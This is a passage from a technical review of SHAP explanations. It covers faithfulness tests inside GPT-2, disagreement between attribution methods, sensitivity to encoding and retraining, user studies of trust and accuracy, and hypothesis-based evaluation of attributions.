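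Testers can also compare SHAP values with a known answer by using a model whose workings they know, such as a simple formula. Krishna and colleagues point out that real applications, where people need the explanations most, usually have no known answer. Even with a formula, the tester has to decide whether the right answer is a feature's coefficient or its effect relative to the average.

The most direct test is to change a feature and run the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues did in their experiments on recourse and spurious features. Researchers can also intervene inside a neural network.

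### SHAP for features inside a language model

In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP values with interventions inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, so that people can try to interpret them separately. Theirs had 32,768 features. The task was to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews, and the experiment had four steps:

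1. They trained two probes, small classifiers that predict a sentence's sentiment from the features active at its last token. The linear probe was 76% accurate. The non-linear probe, a small neural network that used only 116 of the features, was 74% accurate.
2. They computed SHAP values for each probe's output on 2,000 sentences, with 100 others as background data, and averaged them for each feature.
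3. They steered GPT-2 by raising one feature's activation and measuring how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.
4. They compared the averaged SHAP values with the steering effects for the 116 features, using Spearman's rank correlation. For size, they ignored the signs of both. For direction, they kept them.

| Score for each feature | Linear: size | Linear: direction | Non-linear: size | Non-linear: direction |
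|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41 | −0.01 | not applicable |

After a correction for multiple tests, the only significant correlations among these were SHAP's two for the size of a feature's effect and that of the linear probe's weights for its direction. SHAP therefore weakly indicated which features mattered to GPT-2, but did not reliably indicate the direction of their effects.

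SHAP may still have described the probes well despite this result, because the SHAP values explain a probe, while steering acts on GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to learn about the language model, but even a perfect explanation of a probe would fail the test if GPT-2 uses the features differently than the probe does. For the linear probe, the SHAP values were exact, so estimation error can't explain the mismatch.

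The averaging is a bigger problem for the direction test. Marginal SHAP values always average to zero when the explained cases and the background data come from the same population, as fever's did in the waiting-room example. Here both came from the same collection of reviews, so the sign of a feature's average depended largely on which sentences were sampled, especially the 100 background sentences, and could hardly have predicted direction.

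Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a test that avoids this problem. For each of 100 sentences, they switched off features one at a time and compared the effects with the SHAP values for that sentence. Among the features active in the sentence, the average correlation for direction was 0.14 with the linear probe and 0.09 with the non-linear one. For size, it was 0.20 and 0.08. So the signs of the individual SHAP values carried a little information that averaging had destroyed.

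In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. They either added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleted the only emotional word from a sentence. They then checked whether SHAP ranked the features whose activation had changed above randomly chosen others. A changed feature ranked higher 79% of the time after an addition but only 52% of the time after a deletion, close to the 50% expected by chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, changing each too little to detect.

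The researchers acknowledge that their early tests used only 20 features at a time, so they could easily have measured a correlation of zero when the true one was 0.4. When they repeated the steering test with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 results was statistically significant after correction. They also acknowledge that even the larger tests could miss modest effects, and that they studied only one model, one layer and one task.

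### When methods disagree

Two explanations of the same prediction can differ because one is wrong or because they were computed to answer different questions. Repeating the calculation with only a new random seed shows how much the SHAP values vary from sampling error. If changing the method, encoding or model produces a larger difference, sampling error alone doesn't account for it.

Krishna and colleagues studied whether different explanation methods agree about the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen methods disagree. They then compared six methods, including Kernel SHAP and LIME, on two tabular datasets, one set of news texts and one set of images. They either increased the sample sizes until the explanations stabilized or used sizes well above those recommended, so sampling error should account for little of what they found.

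Agreement between methods varied widely. In data on 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave partly reversed feature rankings for several defendants. In the news texts, two methods usually put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same positions. But Kernel SHAP and LIME agreed closely on images divided into regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

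Some of this disagreement follows from what the methods compute. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair measures slopes, while the second pair multiplies slopes by distances from a reference. For a feature below its average, a slope and a SHAP value can have opposite signs and both be correct, so an analyst can judge which method is right only after choosing which question to answer.

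A later paper, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), proposes controlling the amount of disagreement while training the model. Reducing disagreement might spare analysts some confusion, but agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness. With Xie and Al-Moubayed's non-linear probe, the rank correlations between SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, yet none of the three predicted the direction of the steering effects. With the linear probe, the three methods agreed perfectly because their formulas are identical for linear models.

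### Changing how a feature is encoded

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested how SHAP values change when age is grouped into ranges such as "under 30" instead of entered in years. They used census data on 46,144 people in Virginia to train tree ensembles that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For some people, grouping moved age by as many as 20 places in the ranking of features by importance. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five places. Isolating one racial group and merging all the others also lowered the average SHAP value of race in every case.

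Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each encoding in these tests. A model that receives only broad age ranges can't distinguish people within a range, so it may well rely less on age. A lower SHAP value for age can then correctly describe a different model. The data had only eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts each category of a feature, such as each occupation, as a separate column.

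In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on an older census data set and kept it fixed. He then replaced each age with the midpoint of its range before passing it to the model. He tried six versions, using 3, 5 or 10 ranges of either equal width or equal numbers of people, and explained the same 120 predictions each time. He also repeated the explanations with the original ages and new random seeds to measure how much Kernel SHAP varies with the seed alone.

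Age's SHAP value changed by more than this sampling noise in all six versions, and the median ratio of change to noise ranged from 2.4 to 59. Depending on the version, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in age's SHAP value even though their predicted class stayed the same. The feature rankings hardly changed. Their median rank correlation with the original ranking was above 0.979, and the top three features stayed the same. Patel's study confirms that encoding affects the size of a SHAP value, but gives no sign that it usually changes the order of the features.

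Patel proves that these changes are not errors by Kernel SHAP. With three age ranges of equal width, everyone younger than about 41 enters the model as 29.2 years old. The SHAP values for a 40-year-old are therefore exactly those of the unchanged model for a person aged 29.2, compared with background data whose ages have been rounded in the same way. They are correct for the rounded input but not for a person aged 40. An analyst who reports SHAP values should state how the data entered the model, including any rounding.

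Hwang and colleagues also found that a model's owner can influence how important a protected feature appears in the SHAP values shown to an auditor.

### Retraining with correlated features

Companies retrain their models regularly, and many training procedures are partly random. Some, for example, fit each tree to a random sample of the data. If two columns carry nearly the same information, one version of the model may rely on the first and the next version on the second, though both may predict equally well.

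In a preprint from May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They define the three terms as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first is more important in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure might produce.
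- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, without ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of local accuracy.)

A feature ranking cannot always be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose a column $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, and training sometimes produces a model that uses only $x_1$ and sometimes one that uses only $x_2$. A complete ranking must put one column above the other, and if it is also stable, it must keep that order for both models, which makes it unfaithful to one of them. The same argument works for any two features whose order of importance differs between models.

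This reasoning is correct, and readers can check it without waiting for peer review. Caraker and colleagues also verified it with Lean, a program that checks proofs. But the theorem shows little more than that a single ranking can't match two models that disagree. It applies to any measure of importance and doesn't show that SHAP describes any one model incorrectly. It also assumes that retraining can reverse the order of the features, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

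The main experiment used a breast-cancer data set with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. The researchers trained 50 tree ensembles and ranked the features in each by mean absolute SHAP value. The perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, changed order at a rate of 48%, where 50% is the maximum. The rate was above 10% for 162 pairs (37%). Some of these changes occurred because the patients were divided into training and test groups differently for each model. With a fixed division, the number of pairs above 10% fell to 102 (23%).

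A separate experiment with neural networks shows that sampling error is not the main cause of the instability. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable by the same standard. When Caraker and colleagues kept one network and recomputed its Kernel SHAP values 20 times with new background samples, only 11% were unstable, and 4% when the background samples were larger.

Correlation alone isn't enough to make a ranking unstable. In a data set of 32,581 loans, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was always clearly more important, and no pair of features had an unstable ranking. Rankings also never changed when the researchers retrained the tree ensembles on the same data without random sampling, because this gives the same model every time.

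Caraker and colleagues then surveyed 77 public data sets, counting a data set as unstable if even one correlated pair of features, however unimportant, changed order in more than 10% of 20 models. By this criterion, 52 data sets (68%) were unstable. Their introduction describes this figure as the share of data sets in which the most important feature changes, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports. Data sets with many features have many correlated pairs, which helps explain why the share was 93% among those with at least 20 features and 35% among the rest. The researchers call 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models can miss unstable pairs. But testing only 20 models can also make stable pairs look unstable. A pair that truly changes order in 5% of models has about an 8% chance of exceeding the threshold.

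Instability can also affect the explanation a single person receives. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and several correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and compared the main reasons for refusal across them. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on the model, most often switching between salary and bonus.

Their remedy is to average SHAP importance over at least 25 retrained models and to report ties between features that the average can't separate. They state that this brings the rate of changed orders below 1%, as it did on their synthetic data. For perimeter and area in the breast-cancer data, the rate was still 30% when they averaged over 25 models. It fell to zero when they averaged over 50, but that result means little because there were only 50 models to average. Independent researchers would need to repeat these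 experiments before anyone relied on the numbers.

Whether averaging across models is appropriate depends on what someone wants to explain. For a scientist who wants to know which measurements help predict cancer, changes in the ranking caused by the random seed are errors, so the average is more useful. But an applicant refused by a bank was judged by one particular model, and an average over 25 models wouldn't explain that decision. If that model relied on salary and its successor relies on bonus, their SHAP explanations can differ and both be correct.

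## Studies of people who work with SHAP explanations

A refused applicant needs a SHAP explanation that describes the bank's model correctly, and then has to interpret it correctly. Deletion tests and retraining can't show whether people interpret explanations correctly. Most studies of this question ask people for their opinion of an explanation, and fewer test whether it improves their decisions.

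### Dividing credit in two short stories

The 2017 paper already included a user study. Lundberg and Lee recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each person one of two short stories. Thirty people read the story about the sickness score and divided its 2 points between fever and cough. The other 52 read about three men who together won one dollar for each question the best of them answered correctly. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they won 5 dollars, which the participants divided among them.

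The third man never adds anything to the winnings, so his Shapley value is zero. If the first man arrives before the second, he adds 5 dollars and the second adds nothing. If the second arrives first, he adds 4 dollars and the first adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives the first man (5 + 1)/2 = 3 dollars and the second (0 + 4)/2 = 2 dollars. People can reach the same split without knowing Shapley's rule, by reasoning that the two men should share the first 4 dollars equally because either could have won them, and that the fifth should go to the first man because only he could have won it.

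Lundberg and Lee report that participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. The sickness score is weak support for Shapley's rule in particular, because simply halving the 2 points also gives each symptom 1. The quiz distinguishes between more rules, since giving everything to the winner would produce 5, 0 and 0, and dividing in proportion to correct answers would produce about 2.78, 2.22 and 0. But Lundberg and Lee published only the most common answer to each story, which a minority of the participants may have given.

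The participants also knew the rule that produced the score or the prize. Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. SHAP users, however, usually see the credits and have to work out what the model does. Someone may find the credits of +1 and +1 fair and still wrongly predict that the patient's score drops without the fever. The study tested whether a division of credit seems fair, not whether it helps people understand an unknown model.

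### How people read and rate the plots

In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists who used SHAP plots and similar tools to examine models. Many misread the plots and trusted them too much, despite their technical training. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) says this over-trust is especially common with widely used tools, and warns that people tend to take SHAP's plots at face value.

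In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations with the EU's data protection law in mind. One thought SHAP helped people understand the model, but two thought it might mislead people, and another called the plot "too difficult for me". Some still expected it to show customers which parts of a decision to ask more about.

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health professionals' views, reports that they were confused by decimals, negative numbers and outputs that don't add up to 100%. SHAP values usually have all three properties, and converting them to positive percentages would hide whether each input raised or lowered the prediction.

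Clinicians tend to like SHAP, although the two results below don't show that it helps them diagnose more patients correctly. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff preferred SHAP to explanations that describe what would have to change for a different prediction and to explanations that give a simple rule. They found its bar charts quick to read under time pressure. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report combining SHAP with text from a language model increased their trust, and 9 said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid.

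Preferences also depend heavily on presentation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another method, Occlusion-1, among medical students and the general public. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for format. It remained only when Occlusion-1 was shown as text and SHAP as a chart, so people may have preferred the text format.

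Clinicians in two small studies also favoured SHAP combined with another form of explanation. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts rated explanations of a text-processing model and found SHAP plots organised by symptom, with a written summary, easier to interpret than the usual plots organised by word. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 health professionals in Bangladesh each considered three cases of maternal health risk. They chose a combination of SHAP and readable rules in 30 of 42 responses, and a black-box model with SHAP alone in 10. All 14 had less than five years of clinical experience, so more experienced colleagues might have chosen differently.

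Some models don't deserve trust, so high trust isn't always a good sign. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested six kinds of visual explanation, including two SHAP plots, on seven loan recommendations from biased models. Comprehension and trust were inversely related. A plot that helps people notice unfairness may therefore score badly in a survey that uses trust to measure quality.

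### An experiment on reviewing risky cases

In a more demanding test, published in April 2026 as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues compared eight variants of SHAP with one another and with no explanation. The 37 participants made 3,735 case reviews, about 100 each. The cases came from five data sets, covering maternal health, German loan applicants, incomes, home-equity credit and real card payments. A logistic regression or an ensemble of decision trees scored each case.

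The screen showed the model's score and the case's data. It also showed, except in the control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Each participant saw several conditions in random order without knowing which was which, and the layout stayed the same.

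The variants differ in what replaces an absent feature. The researchers tested fixed references, the marginal and conditional rules, and three less common choices: uniform (random values spread evenly over a range), counterfactual (cases altered to get a different prediction), and filtered (background cases whose outputs lie in a chosen range).

| Variant | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
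| Reference of zeros | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 |
| Reference of averages | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 |
| Marginal, values drawn together | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 |
| Marginal, values drawn separately | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 |
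| Counterfactual | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 |
| Filtered | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 |

These numbers are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, the baseline is no explanation, so a value above 1 means higher odds of a correct decision or of a higher confidence rating than without one. For clarity, the baseline is the average explanation. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

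No variant clearly improved accuracy, since every interval in that column includes 1, but the intervals are wide. If reviewers without an explanation were right 80% of the time, the best estimate in the table, 1.19, would raise this to about 83%, with an interval from about 76% to 87%. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or some harm. Explanations didn't make the typical decision noticeably faster, and the reference of zeros made it 16% slower and the uniform reference 11% slower.

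Confidence rose most with conditional SHAP, counterfactual SHAP and the reference of averages. If half of all decisions received the top confidence rating without an explanation, about 61% would receive it with conditional SHAP. The claim in the paper's abstract that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is too strong, because the ratios for uniform SHAP and for marginal SHAP with values drawn together were close to 1.

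Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is consistent with this bias but doesn't establish it. The paper doesn't report whether reviewers accepted more of the model's wrong predictions when they saw an explanation, which would be direct evidence. Reviewers did much worse on cases where the model's score was further from the truth, but this may be because they relied on the wrong scores or because those cases were hard for both the reviewers and the model.

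The experiment also tested whether the usual quality scores for explanations predict what people think of them. None of the scores, including those from deletion and insertion tests, had a positive association with clarity or confidence. The variant with a reference of zeros had the best deletion score, but reviewers found it the most confusing. They found the filtered variant the second most confusing, although it had the best insertion score and concentrated its credit on the fewest features, which many researchers assume makes an explanation easier to read. Since no variant clearly changed accuracy, the experiment had little chance of finding a score that predicts usefulness.

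To keep the comparison fair, the researchers trained a network to produce the SHAP values for each variant, as FastSHAP does. They conclude that the differences between variants come from their definitions rather than from approximation error. This is doubtful for conditional and counterfactual SHAP. The network's top feature matched that of a careful Kernel SHAP calculation in only 63% of cases for conditional SHAP and 53% for counterfactual SHAP, compared with 80% to 90% for most variants. These two variants also raised reviewers' confidence the most, so reviewers may have become more confident after seeing explanations that were partly wrong.

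Although the abstract mentions professional analysts, only 5 of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Depending on the data set, between 10% and 38% of the participants said they knew the subject. Five of the seven researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, which gave them access to real transactions that outsiders can't inspect. The main finding is unfavorable to companies that sell explanations. The researchers released the records of the case reviews so others can check the analysis.

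### Accuracy, confidence and reliance in other experiments

A prediction may improve decisions by itself, so to find out whether an explanation also helps, researchers have to compare decisions made with both to decisions made with the prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study with 35 neurosurgeons that made this comparison. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when SmoothGrad also highlighted the important parts of the image. Of the changes they made to their decisions because of the highlighting, 31% were for the worse.

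*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no gain in accuracy from explanations. Participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence increased during the experiment. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by accepting all its answers.

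In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 specialists in kidney disease and obstetrics used a system that shows which features matter to its predictions. Their confidence rose significantly, but their diagnostic accuracy did not. The explanations may not be what raised their confidence, because the system also gave them predictions. Senior clinicians put more effort into checking the system's output than junior ones did.

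*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested explanations of advice on shift plans. Participants welcomed the explanations, but they didn't accept more of the advice or feel more confident in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. An explanation can therefore draw attention away from checking the decision.

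More seriously, explanations can make people follow wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when they were given explanations written by a language model. Reliance on wrong predictions increased at least as much as reliance on correct ones, so accuracy didn't improve. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations based on features or rules often added no benefit beyond that of the predictions alone.

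*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, which the paper treats as evidence that transparency can do harm. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment more cautiously, saying that biased recommendations reduced accuracy and visual explanations failed to remove the effect. On that account, the harm came from the bias, which the explanations didn't help clinicians notice.

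In a university thesis, Orlowska studied clinicians' reliance on SHAP. The clinicians saw predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed, with explanations from SHAP or from a decision tree called Araucana. They followed the predictions 86% of the time, though only half of the predictions were correct. If both figures cover the same cases, the clinicians followed at least 36 wrong predictions out of every 100. Without a group that saw only the predictions, it's impossible to tell how much of this compliance came from the explanations. The clinicians also rated SHAP as easier to understand and more helpful than Araucana.

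These studies differ in their participants and tasks. The crowd workers in 2017 divided credit in stories whose rules they knew, while the cardiologists gave opinions on reports about heartbeats. The neurosurgeons and fraud reviewers made decisions that researchers could mark as right or wrong. Favourable results come mostly from the studies that asked for opinions. When researchers measured performance, adding explanations to the prediction rarely produced a clear improvement, either for professionals or for other participants.

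One likely reason is that a faithful explanation shows why a model gave its output, not whether the output is right. If a model wrongly flags a payment because the amount is large, a correct SHAP value will attribute the flag to the amount. To see the mistake, a reviewer needs outside knowledge, such as that the customer is buying a car. None of these experiments tested whether SHAP helps developers find faults in a model, which it may be better suited to do.

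### When the explanation matches a belief

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, or to interpret evidence as supporting it. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, tested for this bias at a public employment agency in a European country. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors judged whether newly registered people had a low, medium or high risk of long-term unemployment. The counsellors first saw a model's assessment, which they could keep or replace, and then rated their confidence in the final judgement from 1 to 5. In three of the six job centres, they also saw the six features that SHAP ranked as most influential.

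The researchers didn't ask the counsellors what they believed. They fitted a statistical model to the counsellors' final judgements and took the seven features that best predicted them, including age and receipt of a social integration subsidy, as the causes the counsellors had in mind. They then counted how many of these seven were among SHAP's six. The count was possible in all six centres, because the SHAP values existed whether or not the counsellors saw them. The published regression gives these average confidence ratings:

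| | No features in common | Four or more in common |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP hidden | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| SHAP shown | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Showing a SHAP explanation lowered the counsellors' confidence by 0.25 when the explanation shared no features with their presumed beliefs, and raised it by 0.03 when the two shared four or more. Wan and colleagues report the difference, 0.28, as their largest result. Nearly all of it comes from the loss of confidence after unexpected explanations, although they interpret it as a relative boost from explanations that confirm a belief. Such a loss can be sensible caution or bias, depending on whether the counsellor or the model is right.

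The effect was also small in more ordinary cases. It fell to 0.03 when the researchers compared four or more shared features with two or fewer, instead of with none. Wan and colleagues assigned SHAP to whole job centres rather than to individual counsellors, but their significance tests treated the individual assessments as separate observations. With only six centres, this can make the results look more certain than they are. The counsellors had also seen the model's assessment before making their own, and those at half the centres had seen SHAP explanations too, so the seven features may partly reflect the model rather than the counsellors' prior beliefs. The paper doesn't report whether the counsellors' decisions became less accurate.

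Even so, this evidence is valuable because the participants were doing their real jobs. Wan and colleagues worry that when two people have the same predicted risk but different explanations, a counsellor may feel surer about one of them and give that person more help, although the model provides no basis for doing so. The researchers recommend teaching decision-makers how the algorithm works in general and discouraging them from reading explanations as real-world causes.

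Some researchers use "confirmation bias" for a broader kind of over-trust. In *HIVE* (2021), people who judged explanations of image classifiers tended to believe both correct and incorrect predictions. They still gave correct predictions somewhat higher confidence ratings, so they could partly tell the difference.

The review of hospital staff's views found that they want explanations mainly to validate predictions and guide decisions, and that acceptance depends partly on whether the explanations agree with clinical knowledge. Checking for agreement can be reasonable, since a doctor is right to be suspicious of a model that relies on something medically absurd. But agreement is much weaker evidence that a prediction is right, because a wrong prediction can also have a plausible explanation.

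Researchers, too, can judge explanations by whether they match their own expectations. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that its researchers checked their explanations of a language model before the study and considered them good if they highlighted the words the researchers would have chosen. The paper calls this "explanation confirmation bias". Writing down expectations before seeing the attributions at least makes it harder to adjust them afterwards.

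## Testing a stated hypothesis with SHAP values

A researcher who writes down an expectation still needs a way to check whether the attributions match it. This can be easy with tabular data, because a column such as age has a meaning. Anyone can compare a statement like "applicants under 25 get negative SHAP values for age" with the computed values.

A single pixel has no clear meaning on its own. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinician who uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from images. The heat maps highlight fat in the liver, a known sign of such disorders, so the clinician assumes that the model has learned to detect fatty liver. This is the clinician's interpretation, because a heat map shows only which pixels received credit for the prediction. The same pixels also contain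 information about the liver's size, outline and position, and the model may have responded to any of these.

Teneggi and Sulam (2024) point out in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* that a heat map over a face doesn't show whether the model used skin colour, sex or something else. To connect attributions with a concept, a researcher has to state what the attributions should look like if the model uses that concept, and then count how often they match that description.

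### From one explanation to a rule

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) developed this idea in *ExSum* for text, where words have meanings. They studied a language model trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In one positive sentence, "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48 and "for" had −0.02. A reader might conclude that strongly positive words contribute a lot to the model's prediction and words like "for" contribute nothing.

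To test this, Zhou and colleagues wrote it as a rule with two parts. One part states which words the rule applies to, here those with a higher sentiment score than "memorable". The other states how their attributions should behave, here that the SHAP value lies between 0.48 and 1. They then calculated three measures:

- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies, which was 1.6%.
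- Validity is the share of those words whose SHAP value lies in the predicted range. It was only 3.1%.
- Sharpness is the probability that the SHAP value of a random word from the whole collection falls outside the range. It was 99.8%, so the rule made a very specific prediction, which was nearly always wrong.

Widening the range to between −0.01 and 1 raised validity to 90.4% but cut sharpness to 28.6%. The rule was then usually right, but it excluded little more than negative values. The guess about words like "for" also did badly, since only 64% of such words had SHAP values between −0.05 and 0.05. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because SHAP removes these words by masking them, which leaves an ungrammatical sentence, and the model gave such sentences more negative predictions.

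They also wrote nine rules that together covered every word. They tuned the rules on 300 sentences to reach 90% validity, then tested them on 1,910 others, where validity was 89.4%. A validity score means little without a chance baseline, and here a randomly drawn SHAP value would have fallen in the predicted range about 75% of the time.

### Measuring semantic match

Cinà and colleagues extended these rules to concepts that no single feature represents. They write a hypothesis as "if A, then B", where A describes the cases the hypothesis covers and B describes the expected attributions. For a model that classifies road scenes as safe or dangerous, A might be "the image contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing" and B might be "at least 80% of the attribution lies on the crossing". Someone has to mark the crossing in each image because the model's inputs are only pixels.

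Validity is then the probability of B given A. Cinà and colleagues object that it depends on a sharp cut-off. If B requires a SHAP value of at least 0.3, two models can have the same validity even if the SHAP values of one are clustered and those of the other are widely scattered. They therefore add two scores based on a distance between explanations. The analyst defines this distance to suit the hypothesis. Both scores start from a reference explanation $e_c$, taken from a case that satisfies the hypothesis.

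The median distance is

$$\text{MD}=\operatorname{median}_i\; d(e_i,e_c),$$

where $e_i$ is the explanation of case $i$ and $d$ is the chosen distance. A small value means that most explanations resemble the reference. The other score, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), concerns only cases that meet condition A. It is the probability that a random case with the expected attributions lies closer to the reference than a random case without them. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what guessing would give.

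In this procedure, semantic match means a small median distance and a high AUC. Cinà and colleagues don't use sharpness, so their scores don't directly penalize a hypothesis that almost any explanation would satisfy.

### A table with a known interaction

Their simplest experiment used artificial data with two continuous features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a yes/no feature, $x_3$. The outcome was positive when

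$$x_1x_3-(1-x_3)x_1+x_2>0.$$

A higher $x_1$ makes a positive outcome more likely when $x_3$ is 1 and less likely when $x_3$ is 0. The researchers trained a random forest that separated the outcomes perfectly. They hypothesized that the SHAP value of $x_1$ is positive when $x_1$ is negative and $x_3$ is 0.

When Cinà and colleagues measured distance across the SHAP values of all three features, the AUC was 0.99 and the median distance was 0.20. Some explanations were far from the reference because of $x_2$, which isn't part of the hypothesis. After they removed $x_2$ from the distance, the median distance fell to 0.09 and the AUC to 0.92. They conclude that the explanations match the hypothesis reasonably well.

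The lower median distance is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing a coordinate can never increase this kind of distance. The size of the drop does show that much of the spread came from $x_2$. But neither score measures how often the SHAP value of $x_1$ was positive, which is what the hypothesis is about. The validity would measure this directly, but the paper doesn't report it.

### Big and small shapes

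The next experiment used MALeViC, a collection of computer-drawn images with four to nine coloured shapes each. A neural network had to decide whether the only red shape was big or small compared with the others. A shape counts as big if its area exceeds a threshold, which lies on average 29% of the way from the largest area in the image to the smallest. The right answer therefore depends only on the red shape, the largest shape and the smallest.

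The network was 91.5% accurate. For each image, the researchers added up the absolute SHAP values of the pixels inside the red shape's bounding box and divided the sum by the total for the whole image. The distance between two explanations was the difference between these shares. Among their hypotheses were:

- The red shape gets at least 10% of the attribution, and the prediction is correct.
- The red shape gets less than 5% of the attribution, and the prediction is correct.

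No image can satisfy both hypotheses, yet both got a high AUC and a small median distance, which Cinà and colleagues count as a good semantic match. We can't tell from these scores which hypothesis is right. If most shares lie between 0% and 20%, every image is fairly close to every other, including images on the wrong side of the cut-off.

The AUC is almost automatically high here because the distance uses the same share that defines the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis requires a share of at least 10%, and a useless explanation method gives each image a random share, spread evenly between 0% and 20%. If the reference image has a share of 15%, every image that satisfies the hypothesis lies within 5 percentage points of it and every image that violates the hypothesis lies farther away, so the AUC is exactly 1. Averaged over all possible reference images, the AUC is still about 0.92. A high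 AUC in this experiment is therefore hardly evidence that the model uses the concept.

The red shape's share of the attribution was small throughout, so the researchers tested whether the network also relied on the largest and smallest shapes. Together, the three relevant shapes usually got less than half of the attribution. Cinà and colleagues write that this proves the model relies on spurious correlations.

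That conclusion is too strong. Absolute values can't cancel, so small errors in thousands of background pixels add up. If errors of the same size affected every pixel, a shape that covers 5% of the image would get 5% of the attribution from errors alone. Pixels just outside a shape also help show where it ends, and therefore how big it is. A more direct test would be to move or recolour the irrelevant shapes and check whether the network's answers change.

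### Photographs of vehicles and animals

The same team then trained a network on VOC2006, a collection of 5,307 photographs, to recognise whether a photograph contains a vehicle, with 87.6% accuracy. This time they varied the minimum share of the attribution that the marked objects should get under the hypothesis. With a minimum of 90%, the median distance was about 0.45. The reference images had shares of at least 90%, so a typical photograph's share was around half.

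Cinà and colleagues conclude that the network focuses substantially on the objects, as it should. But they don't compare the shares of attribution inside the marked boxes with the area the boxes cover. If the boxes fill half of a typical photograph, randomly scattered attributions would also put half of the total inside them. The result supports their conclusion only if the boxes cover much less than half the photograph.

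### A model that reads only the first sentence

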